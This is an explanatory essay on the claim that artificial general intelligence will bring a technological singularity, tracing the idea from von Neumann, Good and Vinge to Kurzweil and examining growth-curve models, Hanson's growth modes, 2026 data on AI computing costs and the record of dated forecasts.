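# The claim that artificial general intelligence will bring a technological singularity, and whether capital could grow beyond it

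## What the singularity claim says and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives technical change beyond human prediction or control. Most versions of the idea start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do intellectual work in all fields at least as well as people. AI research is itself intellectual work, so such a system could help build a better AI, which could help build one better still. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. If it ran far enough, it would produce superintelligence, an intelligence far above the best human minds in nearly every field. Mathematicians, novelists and inventors have proposed versions of the claim since the 1950s, and they disagree about what has to happen, how fast, and how much anyone could know in advance.

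The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where a function has a singularity at a point where its value goes to infinity and the equation stops giving useful results. Theoretical models predict such a point at the center of a black hole, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry. Some models of AI progress also contain a quantity that goes to infinity at a definite date. That kind of singularity is a property of an equation, whereas the technological singularity is a claim about history, which a person can hold without believing that anything will become infinite.

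### From von Neumann to Vinge

People worried about machines outgrowing their makers before computers existed. *The Technological Singularity* (Stephens, 2015) lists Samuel Butler and the historian Henry Adams among the forerunners. In Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872), machines evolve by a kind of natural selection. Adams tried to calculate the acceleration of progress from the amount of coal a society burned, and he named a date, 2025.

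The word "singularity" entered the discussion through a memoir of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalls a conversation with his friend about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. In that sentence, which is the whole record of the conversation, Ulam gives no date, mechanism or forecast and does not mention thinking machines. He also describes von Neumann's mixed record as a forecaster. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War came true, but the calamity he thought extremely likely soon afterwards did not happen.

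The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), where he imagined people setting a good enough machine to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The result could be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the matter. Three years later, Good (1962) sketched a path to that point. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one equal to a human baby, then one equal to the baby Newton. They would teach this last machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

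The third version is the one later writers quote, and it comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he expected an "intelligence explosion", a very fast rise in machine intelligence through recursive self-improvement. Such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one by the end of the twentieth century.

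Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, connected von Neumann's word "singularity" with Good's machine. By his own account, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a turning point that nobody can see past. He compared it to the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He had met this problem as a novelist, because a writer who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

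A decade later Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, turned the thought into an argument, for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that "wake up";
- large networks that do so together with their users;
- interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

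He expected one of them to succeed within thirty years. An acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge pinned himself down: he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. (How such dates have fared is a separate matter.)

Vinge's most distinctive idea in the essay is the horizon of prediction. People can make rough forecasts about technology because minds like their own produce it. When the inventors are cleverer than the forecasters, the forecasters lose this basis for prediction. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at enormous speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. The horizon depends mostly on strong superhumanity,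 because a merely faster mind might be hard to keep up with, but people could follow its thoughts if they had the time.

In the same essay, however, Vinge described some features of a world after the singularity, including minds that would merge, copy themselves and communicate at bandwidths far beyond speech. He also did not treat the singularity as certain. If single neurons compute much more than most researchers believed, he wrote, the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design, and no runaway growth in intelligence would follow. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk on this possibility, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

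Vinge also explained how his view differed from von Neumann's. Both expected a future that nobody could foresee, but Vinge thought this would happen only if technology created something smarter than human beings. Without that, he thought, technical progress would bring only a glut of riches.

### Kurzweil's version

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for his work on text and speech recognition, popularized the idea. He predicts that AGI will arrive by 2029, that people will begin to merge with machines during the 2030s, and that the singularity will come in 2045.

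Kurzweil said in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) that by AGI he means "a computer can do anything a human can do". This is a stricter test than the usual one, because he wants a single system to match the expert in every field at once, which no human does. He told an audience, as reported in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), that he expects robots the size of molecules to enter the brain through the capillaries in the 2030s and link it to computers in the cloud. He expects this merger to be complete by 2045.

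Kurzweil's account of what happens in 2045 has changed. In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he calls the merger of people and machines "just the precursor". The singularity itself comes after machines gain access to their own design and improve themselves in ever quicker cycles, until technical progress moves too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. In the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he uses "singularity" to mean the merger itself, in which people extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. Fast AI progress alone could bring about the 2005 version, but the 2024 version also requires safe, working brain interfaces that people agree to use.

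The predicted size of the change varies even more. In one answer in the 2005 text, the machine intelligence created in 2045 is a billion times all human intelligence of the day; in another, civilisation's intelligence is "multiplied trillions-fold". In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, the figure is a billionfold increase in people's effective intelligence. In the 2024 book it is millions of times the computing power that biology provides, and in the 2025 lecture it is a millionfold expansion. Daniel S. Smith, a blogger at *The Times of Israel*, quotes definitions from the two books: "a factor of trillions" in the earlier one becomes "millions-fold" in the later one.

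These figures do not all measure the same thing. Some are comparisons of machines with the whole of humanity, others of an enhanced person with an unenhanced one, and computing power is not the same as intelligence. Still, the gap is hard to dismiss. Kurzweil says that the power of information technology doubles about every year, or grows about a thousandfold every ten years. At that pace, a billionfold gain takes ten years longer than a millionfold gain, and a trillionfold gain takes ten years more, yet the date has stayed at 2045. The 2029 date has not moved either, although Kurzweil put the computing power needed to match a brain at ten quadrillion calculations a second (10<sup>16</sup>) in 2005 and at about a trillion (10<sup>12</sup>), ten thousand times less, in the 2024 interview. The later figure was a spoken remark and may have been a slip.

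AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, finds it unclear why a billionfold multiple should mark the date. If machines match people around 2029 and nonbiological intelligence predominates in the 2030s, the profound disruption should happen then, so 2045 looks at best like an upper bound.

Kurzweil is less pessimistic than Vinge about predicting what follows the singularity. He argues that people can reason about life after it, just as physicists reason about the inside of black holes without visiting one. He adds in the 2024 book that "singularity" is a metaphor, that rates of change will not become infinite, and that people will enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt.

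### Three claims under one word

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered so many ideas that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into schools in an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research organisation he founded. Each school has a modest core claim and a strong one.

*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technology speeds up its own development, so people who expect the coming decades to resemble the past ones will underestimate how much changes. Its strong claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

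*The event horizon* is Vinge's school, and Yudkowsky credits it with the original meaning of "singularity". It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that technology that improves on them will bring a future different in kind. The strong form of the claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it would move, you would have to play chess as well as it did.

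*The intelligence explosion* is the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that increases intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of the claim, this loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress begins to depend on the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and on this view superintelligence arrives before physical limits slow progress.

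Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecaster would contradict the event horizon claim by claiming to know what superhuman minds will have done, and would contradict the intelligence explosion claim because those minds would do research much faster than the people whose work set the old pace.

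Vinge and Kurzweil do not fit neatly into the schools. Vinge's 1993 essay contains a full intelligence explosion, with minds creating still better minds on a shorter and shorter time scale, and Kurzweil's 2005 account includes a cycle in which machines redesign themselves. The conflict that Yudkowsky describes therefore also occurs within Kurzweil's forecast. If machines begin to redesign themselves around 2030, there is no obvious reason to expect a trend that people set to hold for the next fifteen years. Kurzweil holds that better computers have always helped engineers design the next ones, so the old trend already includes the feedback. But this answer works only if the feedback stays about as strong once people are no longer involved.

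The strong event-horizon claim also proves less than it seems to, because people can sometimes predict an outcome without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. A spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still be very confident that it will beat an amateur. Most forecasts about growth or employment after AGI concern broad outcomes of this kind.

### The steps of the thesis

The full thesis is a chain of four events: AGI arrives, AI then improves AI, the gains compound so that each round of improvement makes the next one larger or quicker, and the wider world changes beyond recognition.

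Each step in this argument could fail. AGI might arrive but cost so much to run that it adds little to research. AI might improve AI, but the gains would dwindle if each new improvement were harder to find than the last. A superintelligence might still have to wait for factories, clinical trials and laws. How the gains compound also depends on what the AI is improving. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay, which is the time it takes to train a new model. The chip production loop has the longest, because it requires building new chip factories.

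Few authors' claims depend on the whole chain. Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reports it, requires only that the world be transformed, which could happen without AI. Good's argument relies on the two middle links, and he says less about the wider world, apart from the end of work and the problem of control. Vinge's argument requires a mind greater than human, but not necessarily an AI, since in his view enhanced people would also make the future impossible to predict. He expected the compounding too, but it explains the speed of the change more than its unpredictability.

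Kurzweil's claim requires AGI and the transformation, and his later definition also requires a successful merger. He bases his dates on the falling price of computing, so he could drop the chain reaction and still predict 2045. Yudkowsky's claim depends on the chain reaction, because he argues that the gains compound strongly enough to outpace everything else. The economist Robin Hanson's claim requires the least machine intelligence. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argues that machines on a human level, "if not higher", could produce an overwhelming break with past economic trends. Evidence against one link therefore weakens only some of these positions.

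### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Arguments about compounding depend on the shape of the growth curve. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time is constant. Hyperbolic growth is faster than any exponential. Its doubling time shrinks, and it reaches infinity at a finite date. In the table, three quantities start at 1 and reach 2 in year 10.

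| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 200 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 4.0 | infinite |

The exponential quantity doubles every ten years for ever. The hyperbolic quantity takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, and so on. Those intervals add up to twenty years, so it doubles infinitely many times within that period. The three columns are nearly the same for the first decade, and the hyperbolic one is the lowest at year 5. Someone with only noisy data from those years could not distinguish them.

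The equation dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup> covers all three cases. A is AI capability, dA/dt is its growth rate, k is a constant, and p, the growth exponent, describes how strongly present capability feeds back into growth. If p = 0, capability has no effect on its own growth and rises in a straight line. If p = 1, growth is proportional to capability, so capability rises exponentially. If p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and leads to a mathematical singularity (the table uses p = 2). No real quantity becomes infinite, so a model with p above 1 must fail at some point before the date of its singularity. The model can still show that growth would speed up sharply until something outside the equation stopped it.

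Kurzweil's yearly doubling of computing power belongs in the exponential column. An exponential curve has no special point, and the "knee" where it seems to turn upward moves when the axes are rescaled. The 2045 date therefore has to come from a threshold that Kurzweil chooses, which is why the shifting multiples affect the prediction itself. The strong form of the intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds up through its own feedback, requires p above 1.

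### Why capital enters the story

Capital enters the argument at its last step, where machine intelligence affects the economy. Good already expected in 1959 that people would stop needing to work, and Vinge expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs as the singularity approached. Economists use "capital" to mean produced goods, such as machines and chips, that firms use in further production. Karl Marx used it to mean value that grows when its owner buys labour-power, the human capacity to work, and sells what the workers make for more than it cost. If machines could do every job, including making more machines, capital in the economists' sense could multiply without waiting for the human population to grow. It is harder to say what would happen to capital in Marx's sense, since he traced profit to surplus value, the value that workers add beyond the value of their wages,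 and such an economy might employ no workers. The media theorist Atle Mikkola Kjøsen has explored this problem through a thought experiment about whether capitalism could continue without human beings.

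## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the long-run trends behind it

Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that technology speeds up its own development, so the performance of information technology grows exponentially. His evidence comes from two data sets, one on the price of computing and one on the spacing of major events since life began. Other researchers have found a similar acceleration in world population and output. These records leave little doubt that change has sped up over the very long run, but they are weaker evidence about the future, because several curves fit the data almost equally well.

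### How the law works

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, starts from a feedback loop in which an evolutionary process uses the best methods from one stage to create the next, so each stage arrives sooner than the last. He counts biological evolution as one such process and technology as its continuation. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), a collection of short "laws" by scientists and writers, his example is the computer. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now use computers that fill in many details of the next generation's design.

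In a second loop, people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Kurzweil concludes that the rate of exponential growth should itself grow exponentially, which he calls "double" exponential growth.

The last part of the law explains why growth continues when a method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, reaches its limits. Shrinking the transistors on a chip is one example of a paradigm. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, in which growth is slow at first, then fast, then levels off. As one paradigm levels off, another takes over, and the price-performance of computing (the amount of computation a dollar buys) keeps rising. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it.

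Critics of such extrapolations point out that rabbits in Australia also multiplied exponentially until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that technology draws on a growing stock of tools and on human ingenuity working under changing market conditions, neither of which has a comparable limit. He thinks the physical limits of matter and energy will become a problem only in a couple of centuries. He leaves out resources that are plainly limited, such as engineers, chip factories, electricity and investors' money.

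Kurzweil has narrowed the scope of the law. In 2001 he applied it to all technology and to "any true evolutionary process". In the 2024 book it is mainly a claim that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design.

### The price of computing

For the 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, using 49 famous calculators and computers. They span five paradigms, from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. His points curved upward on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and it was doubling every year when he wrote.

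Kurzweil's later charts begin in 1939 with a machine by the German engineer Konrad Zuse and show computations per second per constant dollar. By 2024 he put the total gain at about 75 quadrillion-fold (7.5 × 10<sup>16</sup>), or about 56 doublings in 85 years, one every year and a half. General-purpose processors were at the top of the chart in 2001, but its recent points are graphics and AI chips, which perform huge numbers of simple operations in parallel. The trend continued through this change, which supports the idea that a new method takes over from a stalling one, although the new method was not the carbon nanotubes that Kurzweil had thought promising.

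The chart counts different kinds of operations in different periods. Kurzweil's projections for 2000 onward assume the kind of calculation that neural networks need. He estimated that this was at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculation, a difference equal to about six years of progress at the pace of the time.

Recent data also count against double exponential growth, because computing is still getting exponentially cheaper but the rate has stopped rising. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the field, puts the improvement in AI chips' performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years. The gains were uneven, with almost none until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI also calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of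 2016, which again means a doubling about every 1.7 years. The double-exponential formula that Kurzweil fitted in 2001 implies a gain of nearly 800-fold over the same nine years or so. Epoch AI and Kurzweil do not measure exactly the same thing, but that can hardly explain a twentyfold gap.

### S-curves and the missing knee

Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts from growth curves, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. When a quantity follows the standard S-curve, the logistic, its growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling, it still grows at 99% of its original rate, which nobody could distinguish from exponential growth in noisy data. Yet after only six or seven more of the original doubling times, it reaches half the ceiling and its growth rate has halved.

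Kurzweil accepts that each paradigm follows an S-curve, but he and Modis disagree about the larger curve that the paradigms form together. Kurzweil expects it to stay exponential through this century, because a new paradigm has replaced the old one at least four times in the history of computing. Modis expects the larger curve to flatten too. Four replacements are some evidence that engineers will find a fifth, but to estimate the upper limit, one has to look at the physics and cost of particular technologies.

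Kurzweil describes the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", but an exponential has no "knee" at which such a phase could begin. In his favourite illustration, the inventor of chess asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Kurzweil writes that things become dramatic in the second half of the board, and that computing had just arrived there, after slightly more than 32 doublings. But on every square, the new pile holds one grain more than all the earlier piles together, so an observer on square 10 would have as much reason as one on square 40 to think that growth had just taken off. The second half matters only because its piles become large compared with the emperor's rice fields, which are outside the sequence. In Kurzweil's forecast of AGI, the corresponding comparison is with the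 computing power of a brain.

### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's second data set concerns the pace of change in general. By his account, the first steps of life took billions of years, and the major shifts of the Cambrian explosion, when many animal body plans appeared, took tens of millions. *Homo sapiens* emerged over hundreds of thousands of years, and the first technologies, such as sharp edges, fire and the wheel, took tens of thousands. A paradigm shift took only a century or two by AD 1000, and only a few years by 2001.

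*The Singularity Is Near* plots this story on a chart with two logarithmic axes. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. The events run from the origin of life to the personal computer and lie close to a straight line.

Hypothetical events 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, for example, would fall on such a line. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so each gap is nine-tenths of the time that remained until the present. This pattern is hyperbolic, not exponential. If it continued, the gaps would shrink to nothing at the present, and the chart would have a mathematical singularity there.

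Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, made this objection in 2006 and illustrated it on Kurzweil's chart. Because the horizontal axis counts backward from the present, the line always leads to the date the chart was drawn. A scholar in 1500 who remembered recent events in more detail than distant ones could have drawn a similar line ending in 1500. To show a real acceleration, the chart would have to use fixed calendar dates and apply the same standard of importance to every period.

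The biologist PZ Myers objected that many of the chosen events were arbitrary, especially those in the early history of life. For example, the chart includes the mammals, the apes and the genus *Homo*. Each group contains the next, so they necessarily get younger as the list approaches humans. Later entries are single inventions such as the telephone. A list that followed the ancestry of beetles would have different milestones and give no special place to the past 10,000 years.

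Kurzweil replied by plotting 15 lists of key events that other people had compiled, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. These events also fell roughly along a straight line. This answers the charge that he picked events to suit his theory, but it only partly answers Myers's wider point. The compilers were all modern people interested in how their own world came about, so they could share a bias toward recent and human events without having copied one another. The reply does not address Kelly's objection, because the 15 lists are plotted on the same axis.

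It does not answer Modis's objection either. In 2002 Modis had collected 13 sets of milestones and fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to them. He preferred the logistic, which implied that the rate of change had already peaked. He therefore expected a slowdown, while Kurzweil expected a singularity from similar data.

These weaknesses affect the best-known figure in the 2001 essay, the 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate" that it predicts for the twenty-first century. Kurzweil assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the ten decades run at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the pace of 2000, which adds up to 20,460 years. But apart from the spacing of milestones, he has no measure of "progress" that could be doubling. Computing power per dollar doubles much faster than once a decade, and it doesn't measure progress as a whole.

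### Growth modes and population

World output is easier to define than a milestone, at least in principle. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) used 54 estimates of it that reach back to two million BC. These are necessarily rough, because people lived near subsistence for most of that time and researchers therefore infer output from population. The earliest population figures come from genetic evidence.

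Hanson found that the historical record fits a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years among hunters, 900 years among farmers and 15 years in the industrial economy. His preferred model allows an old mode of growth to overlap with a new one. The transition to farming was sharp because farming mostly replaced hunting, while the transition to industry was gradual because industry and farming complemented each other.

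Hanson then asked what another such transition would look like. The move from hunting to farming made growth about 280 times faster, and the move to industry made it about 60 times faster. A speedup in that range would cut a doubling time of 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's own answers vary with the model and the version of the paper. The earliest comes from a mailing-list message, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*.

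| Version | Model | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 message | Sequence of exponential modes | One month to four years |
| May 2000 revision | Sum of four exponentials | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years |
| May 2000 revision | Three overlapping modes | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
| Later abstract | Both models | Days |

In the abstract of the later version, Hanson uses the words "weakly suggests" for the result, and two or three past transitions can't support much more than that. The timing is even less certain. In the overlapping model, a new mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996 if it had needed as much growth beforehand as its predecessors did. The industrial mode in the same model has an estimated underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy should be approaching by now. But world output has lately grown about 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years.

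Even so, Hanson's model has one advantage over a smooth curve for thinking about the singularity. It allows a long period of steady growth to end suddenly with no warning in the growth rate. The warning might instead come from a small part of the economy that already grows at the new speed. Hanson's tentative example is science, where the number of journals had doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double.

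In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a hyperbolic formula in *Science* that fitted about two thousand years of population estimates. It made world population roughly equal to 179 billion divided by the number of years remaining until late 2026. The formula has a mathematical singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026, when the predicted population becomes infinite. For the year 2000 it gives 6.9 billion people, not far above the actual 6.1 billion. For 2020 it gives about 27 billion, but the actual figure was 7.8 billion. The singularity date has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive.

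In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the long acceleration. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. Better techniques then produce more food, which supports more people. If the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, the growth exponent p equals 2 and growth is hyperbolic. Kremer also tested his explanation without fitting a curve. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If he was right, the larger regions should have developed better technology and denser populations. By about 1500, the regions' technology and population density matched their order by size, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

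The acceleration stopped because people had fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer produced extra people. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. The hyperbola had described centuries of history, but it failed within a decade or so of its publication because the equation did not include this fall in fertility. A single hyperbola also failed to describe world output. The one Hanson fitted went to infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, compared with less than 2% for the growth modes.

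This history counts both for and against the singularity. The period of hyperbolic growth is evidence that a loop between ideas and the number of thinkers can speed up growth for a very long time, but its end shows how easily such a loop can stop. In an AI version of the loop, machines would need to take the place of the extra people.

### Computing capacity and the cost of AI in 2026

The world's stock of computing power for AI is growing much faster than the price of chips is falling. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

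Better chips account for less than half of this growth. If performance per dollar rises 49% a year and total capacity 150%, buyers must be spending about two-thirds more each year. That is Kurzweil's second loop, in which success attracts money, and it has a limit that the first loop lacks. Ten more years at that pace would multiply spending by more than 170. AI chips already cost several hundred billion dollars a year, so annual spending would then be comparable to the output of the world economy. Hanson noted that processes that grow much faster than the economy almost always slow down when the economy's size begins to limit them. The rare exceptions are his new growth modes. AI computing could be one of them, but its fast early growth doesn't prove it, because the processes that later slowed down also grew fast at first.

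Software makes AI cheaper as well. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. These benchmarks are standard tests of AI ability, covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. They estimate that the cost of AI has fallen six times as fast as that of computing.

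The price of a given score falls fastest just after AI first reaches it, by about 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to about 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early drop reflects shrinking profit margins rather than better technology. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these causes. It estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold a year, and that better algorithms account for about a threefold fall once the effects of competition and cheaper hardware are removed.

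A different method gives a much smaller figure. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality-adjusted price index from about 21,000 posted prices for models. The index fell by about half each year over 2025 and 2026. The method that statistical agencies use for software, which tracks each model's price separately, shows a fall of only about 10% a year. Part of the gap with the 13-fold figure arises because Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu tracked prices across the market.

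Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for all that text, which cancelled out the lower price per word. Buyers do get better answers for the money. But whether cheaper AI leads to an abundance of machine researchers depends on the cost of finished research, which may fall much more slowly than the cost of passing an old test.

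### From cheaper computing to intelligence

A trend in computing cost can show when a given amount of hardware will become affordable. Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second, to get 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second. He pointed out that even a large error in this figure would move the date by only a few years. The argument is sound as long as the trend holds. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, a thousandfold error moves the date by ten years. At the recent pace of one doubling every 1.7 years, the same error moves it by 17 years.

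The hardware trend cannot show that affordable hardware will think. Kurzweil himself calls hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. In 2001 he thought the most promising way to get the missing software was to scan the brain, eventually with tiny robots in its blood vessels, and copy it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was responding to this sort of reasoning in 2007 when he told *American Scientist* that Kurzweil's writing mixed good ideas with rubbish so thoroughly that it was hard to separate them. The hardware trend is one of the good ideas, but the brain-scanning programme had much less evidence behind it.

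AI developers then found another route, training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data. The networks became more capable as the computing power used to train them grew. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020, and credits most AI progress to this increase in scale. Hardware therefore mattered more for intelligence than Kurzweil's critics had allowed. Hofstadter said in 2023 that recent systems had shaken his belief that human-level machines were far away.

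It is still hard to say at what rate ability grows with computing power. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, and the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without such reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points in autumn 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) places that score above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Nobody knows whether a point at the top of the scale represents the same gain as a point lower down, so the straight line does not prove that intelligence grows linearly while computing power grows exponentially. For the same reason, nobody can infer exponential growth in intelligence from the growth in hardware.

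Cheaper computing does not necessarily speed up growth in the wider economy. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that in many countries and periods, total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grows by a roughly constant amount each year rather than by a constant percentage. Overall productivity has thus grown almost linearly during decades in which computing became exponentially cheaper. Computers that could replace people in most jobs might break this pattern, but the falling price of earlier computers is not evidence that they will.

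The price curve also provides little evidence about recursive self-improvement. People designed the chips, built the factories and invested more money every year, using computers as tools. Steady exponential progress under those conditions is equally compatible with a feedback loop strong enough to run on its own and with a weak one that kept its pace only because people kept adding labor and money.

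## How dated forecasts have fared and what experts now expect

Forecasters have predicted dates for human-level AI and the singularity since the 1960s, and all the dates that have passed were too early. Some of the remaining dates, especially Kurzweil's 2029 date for AGI, look more plausible at the end of 2026 than they did a year ago. Several heads of technology companies say the singularity has already begun. Surveys of AI researchers point to a later date, around the 2040s, but they predate the AI results that have impressed forecasters this year.

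### Dates that have passed and dates still open

AI research began with an optimistic forecast. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, thought that a group of ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Dartmouth and Kurzweil's predictions among its five case studies.

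Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but nobody did. His date was at least 25 years too early, though a single miss does not prove that his estimate was unreasonable at the time.

The roboticist Hans Moravec reasoned from hardware, as Kurzweil did later. In *Mind Children* (1988), he put the brain's capacity at about ten trillion calculations a second, extrapolated the growth of computing, and predicted human-level intelligence in supercomputers by 2010. This forecast is the clearest test so far of dating AI by the price of computing. The hardware trend held, and the fastest supercomputer of late 2010 ran at about 2.5 quadrillion calculations a second, some 250 times Moravec's figure for the brain, but it was nowhere near human-level intelligence. Moravec had already revised his forecast in 1998, moving human-level AI to 2040 and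 intelligence far beyond it to 2050.

Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023, but his wider range, 2005 to 2030, has four years left. Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045 forecasts also lie ahead, but some of his other forecasts have come due. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Luu (2022) points out in *futurist predictions* that by 2016 Kurzweil expected this in 2029. His predicted date had slipped by 18 years in 15 years. That miss matters for his 2045 forecast because his later definition of the singularity requires fast progress in medicine and brain interfaces as well as in AI.

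### Kurzweil's 86%

Kurzweil's supporters often defend his dates by citing his record, usually given as 86% correct. That figure comes from *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), in which he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. The 86% combines the first two groups, which total 127 predictions.

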